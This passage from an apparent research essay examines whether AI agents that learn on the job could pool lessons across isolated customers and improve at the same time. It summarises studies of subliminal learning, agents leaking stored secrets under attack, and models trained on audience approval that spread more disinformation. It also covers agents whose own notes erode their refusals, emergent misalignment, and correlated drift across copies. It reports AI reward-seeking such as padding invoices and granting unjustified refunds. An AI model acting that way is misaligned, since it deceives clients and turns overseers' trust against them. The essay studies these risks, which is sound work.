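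AIs that keep notes can leak too. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which attackers got agents to reveal stored conversations or send stored secrets to an outside service. But the studies that directly test protections for a learning agent's stored state are all controlled experiments, so it's unclear how often such leaks would happen in real use.

If a law firm's AI stays inside the firm and is used only by staff who are allowed to see everything it has learned, none of this breaks isolation between customers. The danger grows when the AI answers questions from outsiders or when its learned state leaves the firm. Even then, the leaked information is mostly facts, such as phone numbers. Leaking them is a serious breach of privacy, but it doesn't give another customer's AI a skill like reviewing contracts.

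### Published work and messages between agents

Some lessons cross because companies publish their AIs' work. Suppose a bank's coding agent finds that two versions of a free software library don't work together, and the bank sends the library's maintainers a correction. The next day, another company's agent can read the corrected code and the bank's explanation. The provider may later train its next model on the same public page. The bank chose to publish the correction, so nothing left its tenant without permission.

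Programmers shared lessons this way long before AI, and agents could do it faster and explain their fixes more thoroughly. But companies publish a lot of software and hardly any contract reviews or tax returns. Public advice can also be wrong or malicious. Yang and colleagues point out that a shared description of a tool is in effect an instruction to every agent that reads it. Agents that distrust public text will be safer, but they'll learn less from it.

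AIs can learn from each other more directly when their companies do business together. If two firms' AIs negotiate a contract, each draft one firm sends becomes part of the other firm's own experience, Dᵢ. Isolation doesn't stop an AI from learning from its own firm's correspondence, so after fifty negotiations it may know where the other firm tends to put its indemnity clauses.

This kind of learning greatly improved a small model in the Gmail experiment, where it trained on a stronger agent's successful examples. But those examples showed how to do the task, while a contract draft shows the result of the other AI's work and little of the reasoning behind it. The other side may also be trying to mislead. A firm would probably learn a good deal about how its regular counterparts negotiate, and much less about how they do the rest of their work.

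### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pick up another model's preferences from data that seemed unrelated to them. They called this subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe Cloud and colleagues' method and largely follow it in their experiments.

1. The researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
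2. They throw away any answer that contains more than numbers and separators.
3. They train another copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Nothing in its training mentions cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The student's answers often express a liking for cats. When Nief and colleagues used wolves instead, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the best adapter size.

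In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this worked only if the teacher and the student came from the same base model. A short calculation shows why that helps. Suppose the student has the base weights θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + τ, where τ is a small change that contains everything the teacher has learned. Their outputs then differ by about Jτ, where J records how strongly each weight affects each output. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJτ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and τ is

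τ · (ηJᵀJτ) = η‖Jτ‖²

which is never negative. So the student moves at least partly in the direction the teacher moved, or doesn't move at all, whatever the text is about. If the student had a different base model, it would have a different J, and the argument would no longer work.

The AIs of one provider's customers meet this condition because they all start from θ₀. It would therefore matter a great deal if useful skills, as well as preferences, could pass between customers this way.

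Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that one model can sometimes pass a skill to another through unrelated data. They trained a teacher model to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, leaving out anything about counting letters or spelling. Training a student model on these answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when both models used adapters only in their attention layers. The teachers scored over 95%. The skill did not transfer when the student had a different base model from the teacher.

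A harder skill transferred less well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. Student models trained only on the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but couldn't predict the numbers. They did somewhat better when they were also given the probabilities the teacher assigned to other possible words. A provider can see those probabilities, but companies that exchange letters normally can't. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a tendency to cheat at chess, which matters more for safety than for pooling. They describe their results as proof that such transfer is possible and don't claim that it's common in real products.

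Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of just an adapter. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. Without the instructions used in training, the wolf student's score fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect when they trained all the weights. They also passed preferences between different base models, so a shared base isn't strictly necessary.

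Sharing a base model still helps a lot, at least when the student sees only text. In one family of small models, 97% of Tang and colleagues' students with the same base as their teacher named the animal more often than every control did, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When student and teacher had different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% beat the controls, with a median rise of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two other families, OLMo and Qwen, for three animals.

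According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the effect depends on a few tokens where teachers with different traits would make different choices. A provider could prevent most of the transfer by hiding these tokens from the student, but it would first have to know which trait to look for.

In ordinary business, a law firm's AI is unlikely to learn much subliminally from other AIs. It would have to train on thousands of outputs from another firm's AI, but in practice it would receive text from many AIs that had learned different things, so their influences would partly cancel. An AI that learns only by writing notes isn't exposed to this, because its weights don't change. The risk is greater for the provider, because if it trains its next model on harmless-looking text from customers' AIs, it may pass on habits that no filter for private information would catch.

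### Improving the update rule

A provider could also use its customers' experience to find out which learning algorithm works best. Each customer's software would try several versions of the update rule, U₁ to U_J, on the customer's own records and measure how much the AI improved with each. Only the scores would leave the tenant. The provider would then choose the version with the highest total,

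Σᵢ scoreᵢ(Uⱼ)

and ship it to everyone. Customers might have to agree even to this, because the software reads their content to calculate the scores.

Averages over many customers can be very precise. Suppose 500 customers use the old rule and 500 use a new one, and the improvement varies between customers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

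10 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.6 points

so the provider could detect an advantage of a little over one point. Differential privacy would cost little here. For one average over 1,000 customers, with scores between 0 and 100 and a budget of ε = 1, the provider would need to add noise of only about 0.1 points.

A better learning rule could help a small firm more than other firms' lessons. In the earlier calculation, a firm with 25 corrections got an error of 0.8 by starting from the shared average. With a rule that let its AI learn ten times as much from each correction, the firm could get an error of 10/25, or 0.4, without the shared average. The tenfold improvement is an assumption, though, and scores only help engineers choose between rules they have already thought of.

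There is little evidence on how much this route matters. Yang and colleagues sketch something similar for evaluators, the tools that judge an agent's work. A coordinator would propose several evaluators, and each organisation would compare their judgments with its own real outcomes and send back only the scores. They know of no system that shares such evaluators between organisations. Cursor's live comparisons show that a provider can measure small improvements across its users, but Cursor was testing new models and used data from its users' sessions.

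The best argument for collecting scores from real customers is that test results may not carry over to real work. No learning method did best on all of the Berkeley team's tests, so these scores would help show which one works best in practice. But a provider can learn a lot from its own employees' work and from customers who have agreed to share, so it may not need scores from everyone else.

### Which channels amount to pooling?

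If the AI used by the accountant with two employees already has useful lessons from thousands of other firms before it sees its first set of accounts, that is pooling, even if no raw data has moved.

Federated agent optimisation passes the test if it works as Yang and colleagues hope. It is still pooling, only with better privacy, so it needs the same kind of agreement from customers. With differential privacy added, her AI would still get the common lessons, such as those about mistakes most firms' AIs make, but it would lose the rare ones, which a small firm is least likely to learn for itself.

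Programmers' agents can draw on a huge public store of code and fixes, so for them published work probably has the same effect as pooling. For the accountant, published work contains only traces of what other firms' AIs have learned. Messages between agents could teach her AI a lot about a few regular clients and suppliers, but that is still one firm learning from its own dealings. Subliminal learning from other firms' AIs would add a little at most, and accidental leaks would give her AI scattered facts that it shouldn't have.

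Improving the update rule is the hardest case to classify. The improved rule draws on every customer's experience and goes to all of them, so it fits the definition of pooling. But choosing the best of 1,000 candidate rules takes only about ten bits of information from all the customers together, and none of it is about accounting. Her AI would start with no more knowledge of the job than under the old rule, though it might learn much faster.

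## Would every customer's AI improve at the same time?

Suppose a provider builds an update rule that lets AIs learn much faster, and turns it on for every customer on a Monday morning. An accountant with two employees gets it at the same time as a bank with 5,000 agents, and neither customer's AI has learned anything yet. By the end of the week, the accountant's AI has done 40 hours of work and the bank's agents have done a total of 200,000 hours.

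### How long the gains would take

A simple model gives a sense of how far apart customers could be. Suppose that after h hours of work on real tasks, an AI has gained

G(1 − e^(−h/1000))

where G is the most it could ever gain by learning that job. The first hours teach it the most. It reaches 63% of G after 1,000 hours and 95% after 3,000. Each agent works eight hours a day, every correction arrives immediately, and agents that share a memory learn from each other's work as if it were their own. The 1,000 hours is an invented figure, so the ratios between customers mean more than the times themselves.

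| | Hours of experience gained per hour | Time to 63% of the gain | Time to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, learning alone | 1 | 125 working days | 375 working days |
| 500 agents in one company, sharing a memory | 500 | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 10,000 one-agent customers, fully pooled | 10,000 | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| The same 10,000, if other customers' hours count for a tenth | about 1,000 | 1 hour | 3 hours |

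The accountant's AI, learning alone, needs about six months to learn as much as the large company's agents learn by eleven o'clock on the first morning. Pooling would save her most of those six months but save the company less than two hours. Data isolation doesn't stop a large company from pooling what its own agents learn within its tenant, so it already has the benefit that pooling across customers would bring.

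All of these times are too short. An agent can't finish a contract review and get a lawyer's feedback in six minutes. Much of the experience would also be redundant, because many of the 500 agents would make the same mistakes on the first morning. If useful experience grew only with the square root of the number of agents, 500 agents would learn as fast as 22, and the company would need about five and a half days to reach 63%. The 10,000 pooled customers would learn as fast as 100 agents and need ten hours, while one agent alone would still need 125 days.

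If it takes 20 working days to find out whether a piece of work was any good, the lone agent needs 145 days instead of 125, while the company and the pool both need about 20. Pooling gives a large company almost no advantage in a job like that. If the results take years, as they may with a badly drafted contract, nobody learns quickly, however many agents they have.

The last row of the table depends on the assumption that a tenth of every hour of experience is useful to other customers and that these tenths eventually add up to the whole job. But perhaps only a tenth of the job is the same for every customer. Then pooling would supply that tenth within minutes, and each AI would have to learn the other nine tenths by itself. A customer with one agent would reach 63% after 112 working days, instead of 125 without pooling. Real jobs are probably somewhere between these two cases, which leaves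 a very wide range.

Barriers inside a company also slow learning. If a law firm has to divide its 500 agents among 20 client teams, each team has only 25 agents, which need a full working week to collect 1,000 hours.

Whether this counts as a simultaneous jump depends partly on whether we count agents or customers. Imagine a provider with 20 companies that run 500 agents each, and 10,000 customers that run one agent each. In the model, the companies' agents have 98% of their gain after the first day, and the others have less than 1%. Half of all agents have jumped, but 99.8% of customers have seen almost no improvement.

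The size of G also matters. In the experiments so far, learning from one stream of work has added roughly 7 to 14 points, so a company's AI could reach 95% of its gain by mid-afternoon and still need a lot of supervision.

### Customers with old records

Some customers wouldn't have to wait. One agent works about 2,000 hours in a year, which in the model is worth 86% of G. If the accountant had kept a full record of that work, with her corrections, and the new update rule could learn from old records as well as from live work, her AI would improve as soon as it had processed the files. So would the AI of every other customer with a similar archive. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel suggests that an AI with human-like learning could read a company's entire Slack and Drive in minutes, and he expects that companies would find it easier to take on than a new employee.

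This seems the most plausible way for customers' AIs to improve sharply at the same time under strict isolation. It wouldn't reach customers with zero data retention unless they had kept their own copies. An archive also shows only what the old AI tried and how people reacted, so the new AI can't learn from it what would have happened if the old one had acted differently.

A lot of what an AI needs to know was never written down. According to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), much of the knowledge of how a company works, including the exceptions, is in the heads of a few experts. Devotion AI Labs, a start-up, wants to sell companies a model that learns this know-how and uses it to improve their prompts. It therefore has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but anyone who has started a job with only the handbook to go on will recognise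 it.

### Can a better algorithm replace experience?

With a good enough update rule, the 1,000 hours in the formula might shrink to 10. One agent working alone would then reach 63% of its gain on its second morning and 98% by the end of the week. Nearly every customer's AI would get much better within days, and pooling would hardly matter. Whether such a rule is possible depends on how much of an AI's ability comes from its algorithm rather than from what it has had time to learn.

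The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on a blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky thought a handful of deep insights separated the AI of the time from something far more capable than people, and that an unnoticed AI project might cross that gap in weeks or hours. Hanson thought future AIs would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". He used "content" to mean anything a mind has learned or inherited that helps it pay attention to the right things. He put the chance of a single hand-built AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

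One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and use those to build still better ones. Yet his team never became radically more productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few big ideas, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He later argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that most of the value in tools is in the more specific ones, and that intelligence is probably similar.

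Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about whether one AI could outrun the rest of the world, but their disagreement also applies to whether a million copies would improve together. If Yudkowsky was right about algorithms, a provider could put most of the improvement into U and ship it to everyone. If Hanson was right about content, somebody would also have to gather the thousands of small lessons. A large company could gather many of them itself, but the accountant would need the pool.

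*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post that scores the two men's predictions, gives Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, but progress came with an enormous growth in computing power. Hanson also made a poor prediction. He had high hopes for Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements, but modern language models use none of it. Cyc had a lot of content but no good way of learning more, so its failure suggests that content isn't worth much without a decent algorithm.

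The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge is mixed. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go in 2017 without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky said this supported his position. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to need little human knowledge. GPT-4, which is much less narrow, learned from a large share of everything people have written. A law firm's AI has little in common with a Go program, because it can't learn what a client wants by playing against itself.

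They also disagreed about whether AIs could pass on what they had learned. Yudkowsky argued that if two AIs each saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concept of it, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language", even if the same programmers had built both. Hanson expected AI designs to converge on a common standard, as most technologies do, which would make sharing easier. The designs did converge, and the post calls this a clear win for Hanson, giving weight averaging as one example.

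Several commenters objected. One called the need for a common starting point and similar early training a "pretty huge obstacle", since most language models don't share either. But one provider's copies all start from the same base model, so Yudkowsky's language barrier would mostly affect sharing between rival providers. Customers of the same provider would have the milder problem of interference.

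Most of the general content that Hanson had in mind, such as how contracts work or what an indemnity is, is already in the base model, θ₀, which every customer gets on the same day. The remaining knowledge is mostly specific to a trade or a workplace. A better algorithm can learn it from fewer examples, but it can't deduce that a certain client never accepts uncapped indemnities. The AI has to wait until the subject comes up. If a firm has twenty clients with odd rules and each rule matters about once a quarter, even a perfect learner needs months to encounter most of them, unless somebody has written them down.

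### Would the algorithm itself arrive suddenly?

Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that every customer's AI might improve at the same time, because many of the parts needed for continual learning already exist. A model's weights contain more facts than a person could learn in several lifetimes, and its context window may hold the equivalent of a 300-page book. But the model has no way to transfer what it reads in the window into its weights. Knoche thinks a method that did this at scale could bring a "step change in general capability".

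He compares it with the last big change in training. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Over six years that length doubled about every 7 months, but from 2024 it seems to have doubled every 4 to 5 months. Many people attribute the change to reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason for longer before answering. The faster rate multiplies task length by somewhere between 5 and 8 over a year, instead of 3.3, but that large difference builds up gradually. If continual learning follows the same pattern, customers will see faster progress but may not be able to tell exactly when it began.

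Knoche also expects that in the first uses, a developer will calculate an update once and give it to many users, for example to keep a model up to date with the news. Such an update would reach everyone at the same time and needn't contain anything from customers.

One commenter replied to Knoche that the bottleneck is data. Labs train models on books, PDFs and similar text, and hardly any of it shows someone failing at a task, getting feedback and then doing better. On this view, the architectures Knoche describes might already be able to learn on the job in a crude way, but nobody has trained them on data resembling that. Another commenter answered that such data would come from deployment. The first replied that a model needs it earlier, to learn how to learn. The big labs could probably afford to collect the data, so removing the bottleneck would take money and time. Learning on the job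 would also be less likely to arrive suddenly, since each new batch of data would presumably make the models somewhat better learners.

Patel has also argued that continual learning will arrive gradually. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compares it with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 could do this impressively in 2020, but researchers have kept improving it since. Patel expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as real progress, but he thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He also expected rivals to work out the first lab's method, copy it and improve on it slightly, so that no lab would gain a large lead.

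Even if he's right, customers' AIs could improve at the same time, because a provider can ship each somewhat better update rule to everyone when it finds one. Customers would then get a series of small improvements, and whether these add up to a jump depends on how close together they come.

A commenter on Patel's essay thinks the improvements could come very close together. In this view, AI agents could speed up research into human-like learning without having it themselves, by writing code, analysing experiments and suggesting what to try next. If the remaining work would take 5 to 15 years at today's pace, they might cut that to 1 to 3. Patel had called this kind of argument "super implausible", because it relies on an AI that can't learn as well as a child to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. The commenter's version is more modest than the one Patel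 was attacking, since the AI only makes human researchers faster. That seems believable, but a lot depends on whether slow coding is what has been holding the researchers up.

Early continual learning might also be shallow. Pretraining gives a model a fairly superficial grasp of almost everything, while reinforcement learning makes it very good at particular skills its developers chose in advance. If learning on the job works more like pretraining, every customer's AI could get to know its workplace without becoming much better at solving hard problems there. Firms would still pay well for that kind of learning, and it could appear everywhere within months. An AI that remembers what it did last week can take on longer projects even if it's no cleverer, but many projects fail on one hard step, and better memory wouldn't be enough for those.

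### What happened when chatbots got memory

AI companies have already given a very large number of users a weak form of local learning. The main chatbots gained memory features between 2024 and 2026, and Knoche describes these as standard in ChatGPT and Claude by early 2026. If activating local learning were enough to cause a simultaneous jump, we should see some sign of a small one.

No provider seems to have published a before-and-after measurement across its users, so it's hard to say how much memory improved the products. If it had transformed them, providers would have had a strong reason to publish the figures. But a modest improvement could easily be hard to distinguish from the effects of the new models that came out every few months.

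Company surveys don't suggest a jump either. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had made any positive contribution to their organisation's earnings. Tech.eu notes that this share is essentially the same as the year before. This is weak evidence, because earnings depend on many other things and may take years to respond, but it suggests that two years of better models and memory haven't had a sudden effect on most large organisations.

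Memory features are also a poor guide to what a strong update rule would do. A profile that records a user's job and favourite programming language saves some typing but doesn't make the model any better at the work. How the features were released may be the most useful part of the precedent. Anthropic, for example, released its dreaming feature to some developers as a research preview. A provider with a much more powerful update rule would have more reason to release it slowly.

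Business customers don't all take up improvements when they become available, either. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In October 2026, 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working AI system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of those whose companies had done so, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who said it took more than a month, and only 13% said it took almost no effort. Many companies have software that is supposed to reduce a swap to changing one line of code.

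Patel would not accept this as a reason to expect a slow spread. He thinks people who blame slow adoption are making excuses for models that can't yet do the job. He points out that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is expensive and they can't be sure whom they are getting. He has a point about the survey, because engineers spend those weeks adjusting prompts and software to a model that can't adjust itself. A model that learned on the job might do much of that work.

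The regulated companies that turned down Anthropic's best models in 2026 did so because of how Anthropic would store their data, and a more capable model wouldn't have changed that. Banks also test a system before using it with customers. If the system keeps changing afterward, the bank has to decide how often to retest it, and no bank has much experience with that. These large customers might wait a year to turn on learning, while small software firms turn it on the same day it's released. The small firms' AI would then start learning earlier but learn more slowly than the large customers' AI, so the two groups might even end up improving at around the same time.

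### The provider as its own largest learner

A provider may decide not to give its customers the strongest form of learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a LessWrong series from June 2026, says AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents to the public whose updates are both unbounded and opaque. Nobody could tell from a test before release what such an agent would be like six months later. The post suggests that companies might instead keep these agents mostly for their own use and share them with a few trusted partners working on hard research problems. Every so often, the company would thoroughly test a snapshot of its internal agent and release it to everyone to replace the previous one.

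The post calls this scenario only "plausible". The scenario assumes that no open-source developer releases an unbounded learner clearly better than what the companies offer, because such a release would pressure the companies to do the same. It also assumes that regulators don't object to a large gap between the AI a company uses and the AI it sells. Bounded updates that people can read may be good enough for most office work, in which case customers could have local learning anyway. The post argues for unbounded updates using examples of harder work, such as mathematics or cancer research. It quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that a language model could invent whole new fields and is sure that it couldn't do so through its context window alone.

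Snapshots would come closer to a true simultaneous jump than anything customers' AIs could learn by themselves. In the notation used earlier, if D₀ stands for the provider's own work, the internal agent's weights become

θ₁ = U(θ₀, D₀)

and the provider can ship θ₁ to everyone as the new base model. The formula contains no customer's experience and no operation P. It is local learning by a single tenant, which happens to be the one tenant that can hand its results to all the others. Isolation protects customers' data from the provider, and it does nothing to limit what the provider learns from its own employees and agents.

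A provider also has a lot of its own work to learn from. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and that total usage is rising rapidly. It claims to have built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less mastered the test fifteen months later. Both companies are describing their own progress, but their agents clearly now do real work that someone can check.

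If a provider ran 10,000 agents on that work, it would collect as much experience per hour as the 10,000 pooled customers in the table, without needing anyone's permission. It could also give its agents better feedback, because it can check whether an experiment reproduces and has people on site who can tell a good result from a lucky one.

Patel points out in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model since February 2026 but didn't release it until June. Once AIs learn from deployment, he argues, a delay like that would lose the company four months of lessons from customers, and a rival with a worse model could use the time to catch up. His argument holds only if the provider can use what its customers' AIs learn. Under strict isolation, an early release brings in money but very few lessons. Isolation could therefore make companies more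 willing to hold back their best learner for longer, which would make each snapshot a bigger jump when it was released.

A provider's agents can also help improve the update rule, U, whereas a law firm's AI can get better at law but can't change the rule. Yudkowsky's explanation of why Engelbart's tools hadn't taken off offers a way to think about how much this would matter. Suppose a team makes one of its tools 50% better. If the tool accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team gets 2.5% better, which probably isn't enough to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the team gets 25% better and may well find another. Similarly, if an AI lab's agents only type code faster, the effect on research soon runs out, but if they do half of the work that limits progress, it might keep going. Hanson replied that the economy is already full of loops in which one improvement helps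 produce another, and they haven't made growth accelerate.

A snapshot could carry only limited knowledge. A provider's agents mostly do software and AI research, with some accounting and legal work for the company itself, so they learn little about running a dental practice. A model trained for months on the provider's internal research might also reveal some of the company's secrets to a customer who asked the right questions, and that customer might be a rival lab. To prevent this, the provider would have to leave out or blur some of the most valuable lessons, as a bank would before contributing to a pool.

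Customers would also have to install the snapshot. For most of the companies in VentureBeat's survey, a new model was not a drop-in replacement, although the LessWrong post describes each snapshot as one. A customer that had trained its own adapter would have to train it again, though written notes would carry over. The accountant, with a few pages of notes and no engineers, could switch the same day. Her AI would then be much better at programming and perhaps somewhat better at reasoning about an unusual tax question, but it would still have to learn about her clients one at a time.

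## Which risks need pooling, and which arise without it?

If an accountant's AI learns only from her own clients, any bad habit it picks up will stay in her office, but nobody at the provider is likely to notice it. If her AI also uses lessons from other firms, the provider can check those lessons before they reach her, but a bad one that gets through could affect thousands of customers.

### Learning whatever a customer rewards

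Before release, a developer chooses what its model trains on, and can remove tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good behaviour. Once the model learns on the job, it learns from whatever work each customer gives it, which nobody has selected with safety in mind. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with how people can become less honest about how they spend their time when their employers reward billable hours. A law firm's AI that earned praise for long invoices might similarly learn to pad them, even if no partner asked it to.

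El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how rewards of this kind change a model. They had two open models with 8 billion parameters write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between competing versions, and El and Zou trained each model on the winning ones. Although they told the models to stay truthful, misbehaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour they checked.

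Most of the increases were small. One model misdescribed products in 2.3% of its pitches before training and up to 2.6% afterwards. The largest relative increase was in the other model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. A company that looked only at its sales figures would think the training had worked. The training runs were short and used a simulated audience, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of selling to real customers.

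An AI might also change its values by thinking about them. The same LessWrong post points out that an agent that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest will find that these goals sometimes conflict, and may decide that one always comes first. An agent that learns can save that conclusion and act on it for months, whereas a chatbot without memory loses it when the session ends. Reflection could also improve an AI's values, and the post has no experiments to show whether it is more likely to make them better or worse.

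### When ordinary work makes an AI less safe

An AI can become less safe even if its customer never rewards bad behavior. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that improve themselves as they work, and tested four parts of an agent that can change. It calls the harmful changes that result from this self-improvement "misevolution".

| What changed | How the agent learned | Result |
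|---|---|---|
| Memory | It saved strategies from three rounds of programming tasks | It refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% |
| Workflow | Software spent 20 rounds searching for the best sequence of steps for coding | Refusals of such requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |
| Tools | It built a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one | It acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, on average across eight models |
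| Weights | Models trained on tasks they had made up themselves | Every model became less safe |

The memory result is the most relevant to current products, because the model's weights never changed. The agent had only read its own notes about fixing software. It then refused harmful requests less often and carried out 20.6% of them, compared with 0.6% before.

Shao and colleagues also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Models that trained their own weights declined gradually. In a separate test with 40 cases, leading models often copied whatever had earned good feedback, even when it was bad for the user. But the researchers wrote the memories of past feedback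 by hand, so the test shows that models can copy such patterns, not how often real work would produce them.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of memory. The researchers had agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, then measured how often they carried out harmful requests. The rate rose for all seven models on all three tests. On a test of browser agents, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. None of the models recovered with further learning, and safety kept declining in longer runs.

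The notes seem to have caused this because they were all about how to get things done, not when to stop. In a second version of the browser test, GPT-4o's rate rose to 51% with notes, but only to 38% when Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, so the longer prompt alone doesn't explain the rise. Giving the agent more notes at a time made it less safe, even though each note was harmless. Adding notes about refusing harmful tasks prevented much of the decline, but the agents then did worse at ordinary tasks.

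These experiments apply fairly well to learning on the job, because the agents learned from the kind of work customers might give them. The main difference is that the researchers measured harm using requests that few accountants would make, such as writing malicious code. An agent that no longer refuses such requests might therefore work in an office for years without causing trouble. The danger is greater if strangers can send it requests, for example by email. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle their notes better.

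### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Changing an AI's weights can also have unexpected effects on unrelated behavior. In the original experiment on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. If a law firm's AI could become generally malicious from learning its colleagues' sloppy drafting, customers would have good reason to avoid weight updates altogether.

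Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared how susceptible different models are. They trained eight open models on each of 13 sets of data, then tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. If r is the share of answers showing a certain misbehaviour, their score is

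Δ = (r after − r before)/(1 − r before)

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. A model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. Qwen's score may be so low because the adapters left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

Domingues and colleagues also trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, which caused almost no misbehaviour. An AI that learns from competent, honest work is closer to these controls than to the models in the main experiment. But other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by rewarding models for cheating on harmless tasks, so a workplace that rewards shortcuts might be at more risk than one that merely does mediocre work.

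Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) are more optimistic in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. It also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the narrow task by step 8 of 40, and its broader behaviour got worse only after that. By stopping training before the effect appeared, a developer could have kept an average of 93% of what the affected models learned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) add in *An Emergent Mirage* that the effect depends heavily on superficial features of the training data.

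However, learning on the job has no natural end. A firm's AI may see similar contracts every day for ten years, so its provider would need a way to stop it from training on tasks it already does well. Even so, emergent misalignment seems less of a worry for ordinary workplaces than the loss of caution that Zhao and colleagues found. Emergent misalignment usually takes bad training data, and most firms' work isn't bad enough to cause it.

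### Would customers' AIs drift in the same way?

Suppose a provider has 1,000 isolated customers, and each one's AI has a 1% chance of becoming unsafe in a given year. If these failures are independent, about ten AIs will fail that year. If they all have the same cause, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail and a 99% chance that none do. The average is ten in both cases, but 1,000 simultaneous failures would be much harder to deal with, and isolating customers does nothing to prevent them.

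All the customers share a base model, θ₀, and an update rule, U, so some of their failures will probably have the same cause. The seven models in Zhao and colleagues' tests came from four developers, and all of them became less safe. Copies of a single model should be at least as similar to each other as those seven were. Domingues and colleagues' scores varied enormously between base models, which suggests that if a provider's base model is fragile, every customer's copy would have the same weakness. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, so the base model may partly determine how the copies' behavior drifts.

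This evidence is indirect because Zhao and colleagues gave every model the same tasks, while a dental practice and a bank would give their AIs very different ones. Different experience might make the AIs behave differently, or it might teach all of them to finish the job and ask fewer questions. The memory experiments make the second outcome seem more likely, since nearly every employer rewards finished work.

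A provider can look for shared drift before release. If it runs 20 copies through different simulated jobs and all of them stop refusing harmful requests, it has found the problem without reading any customer's data. Drift caused by one firm's unusual incentives is much harder to find this way.

### Tests that go out of date

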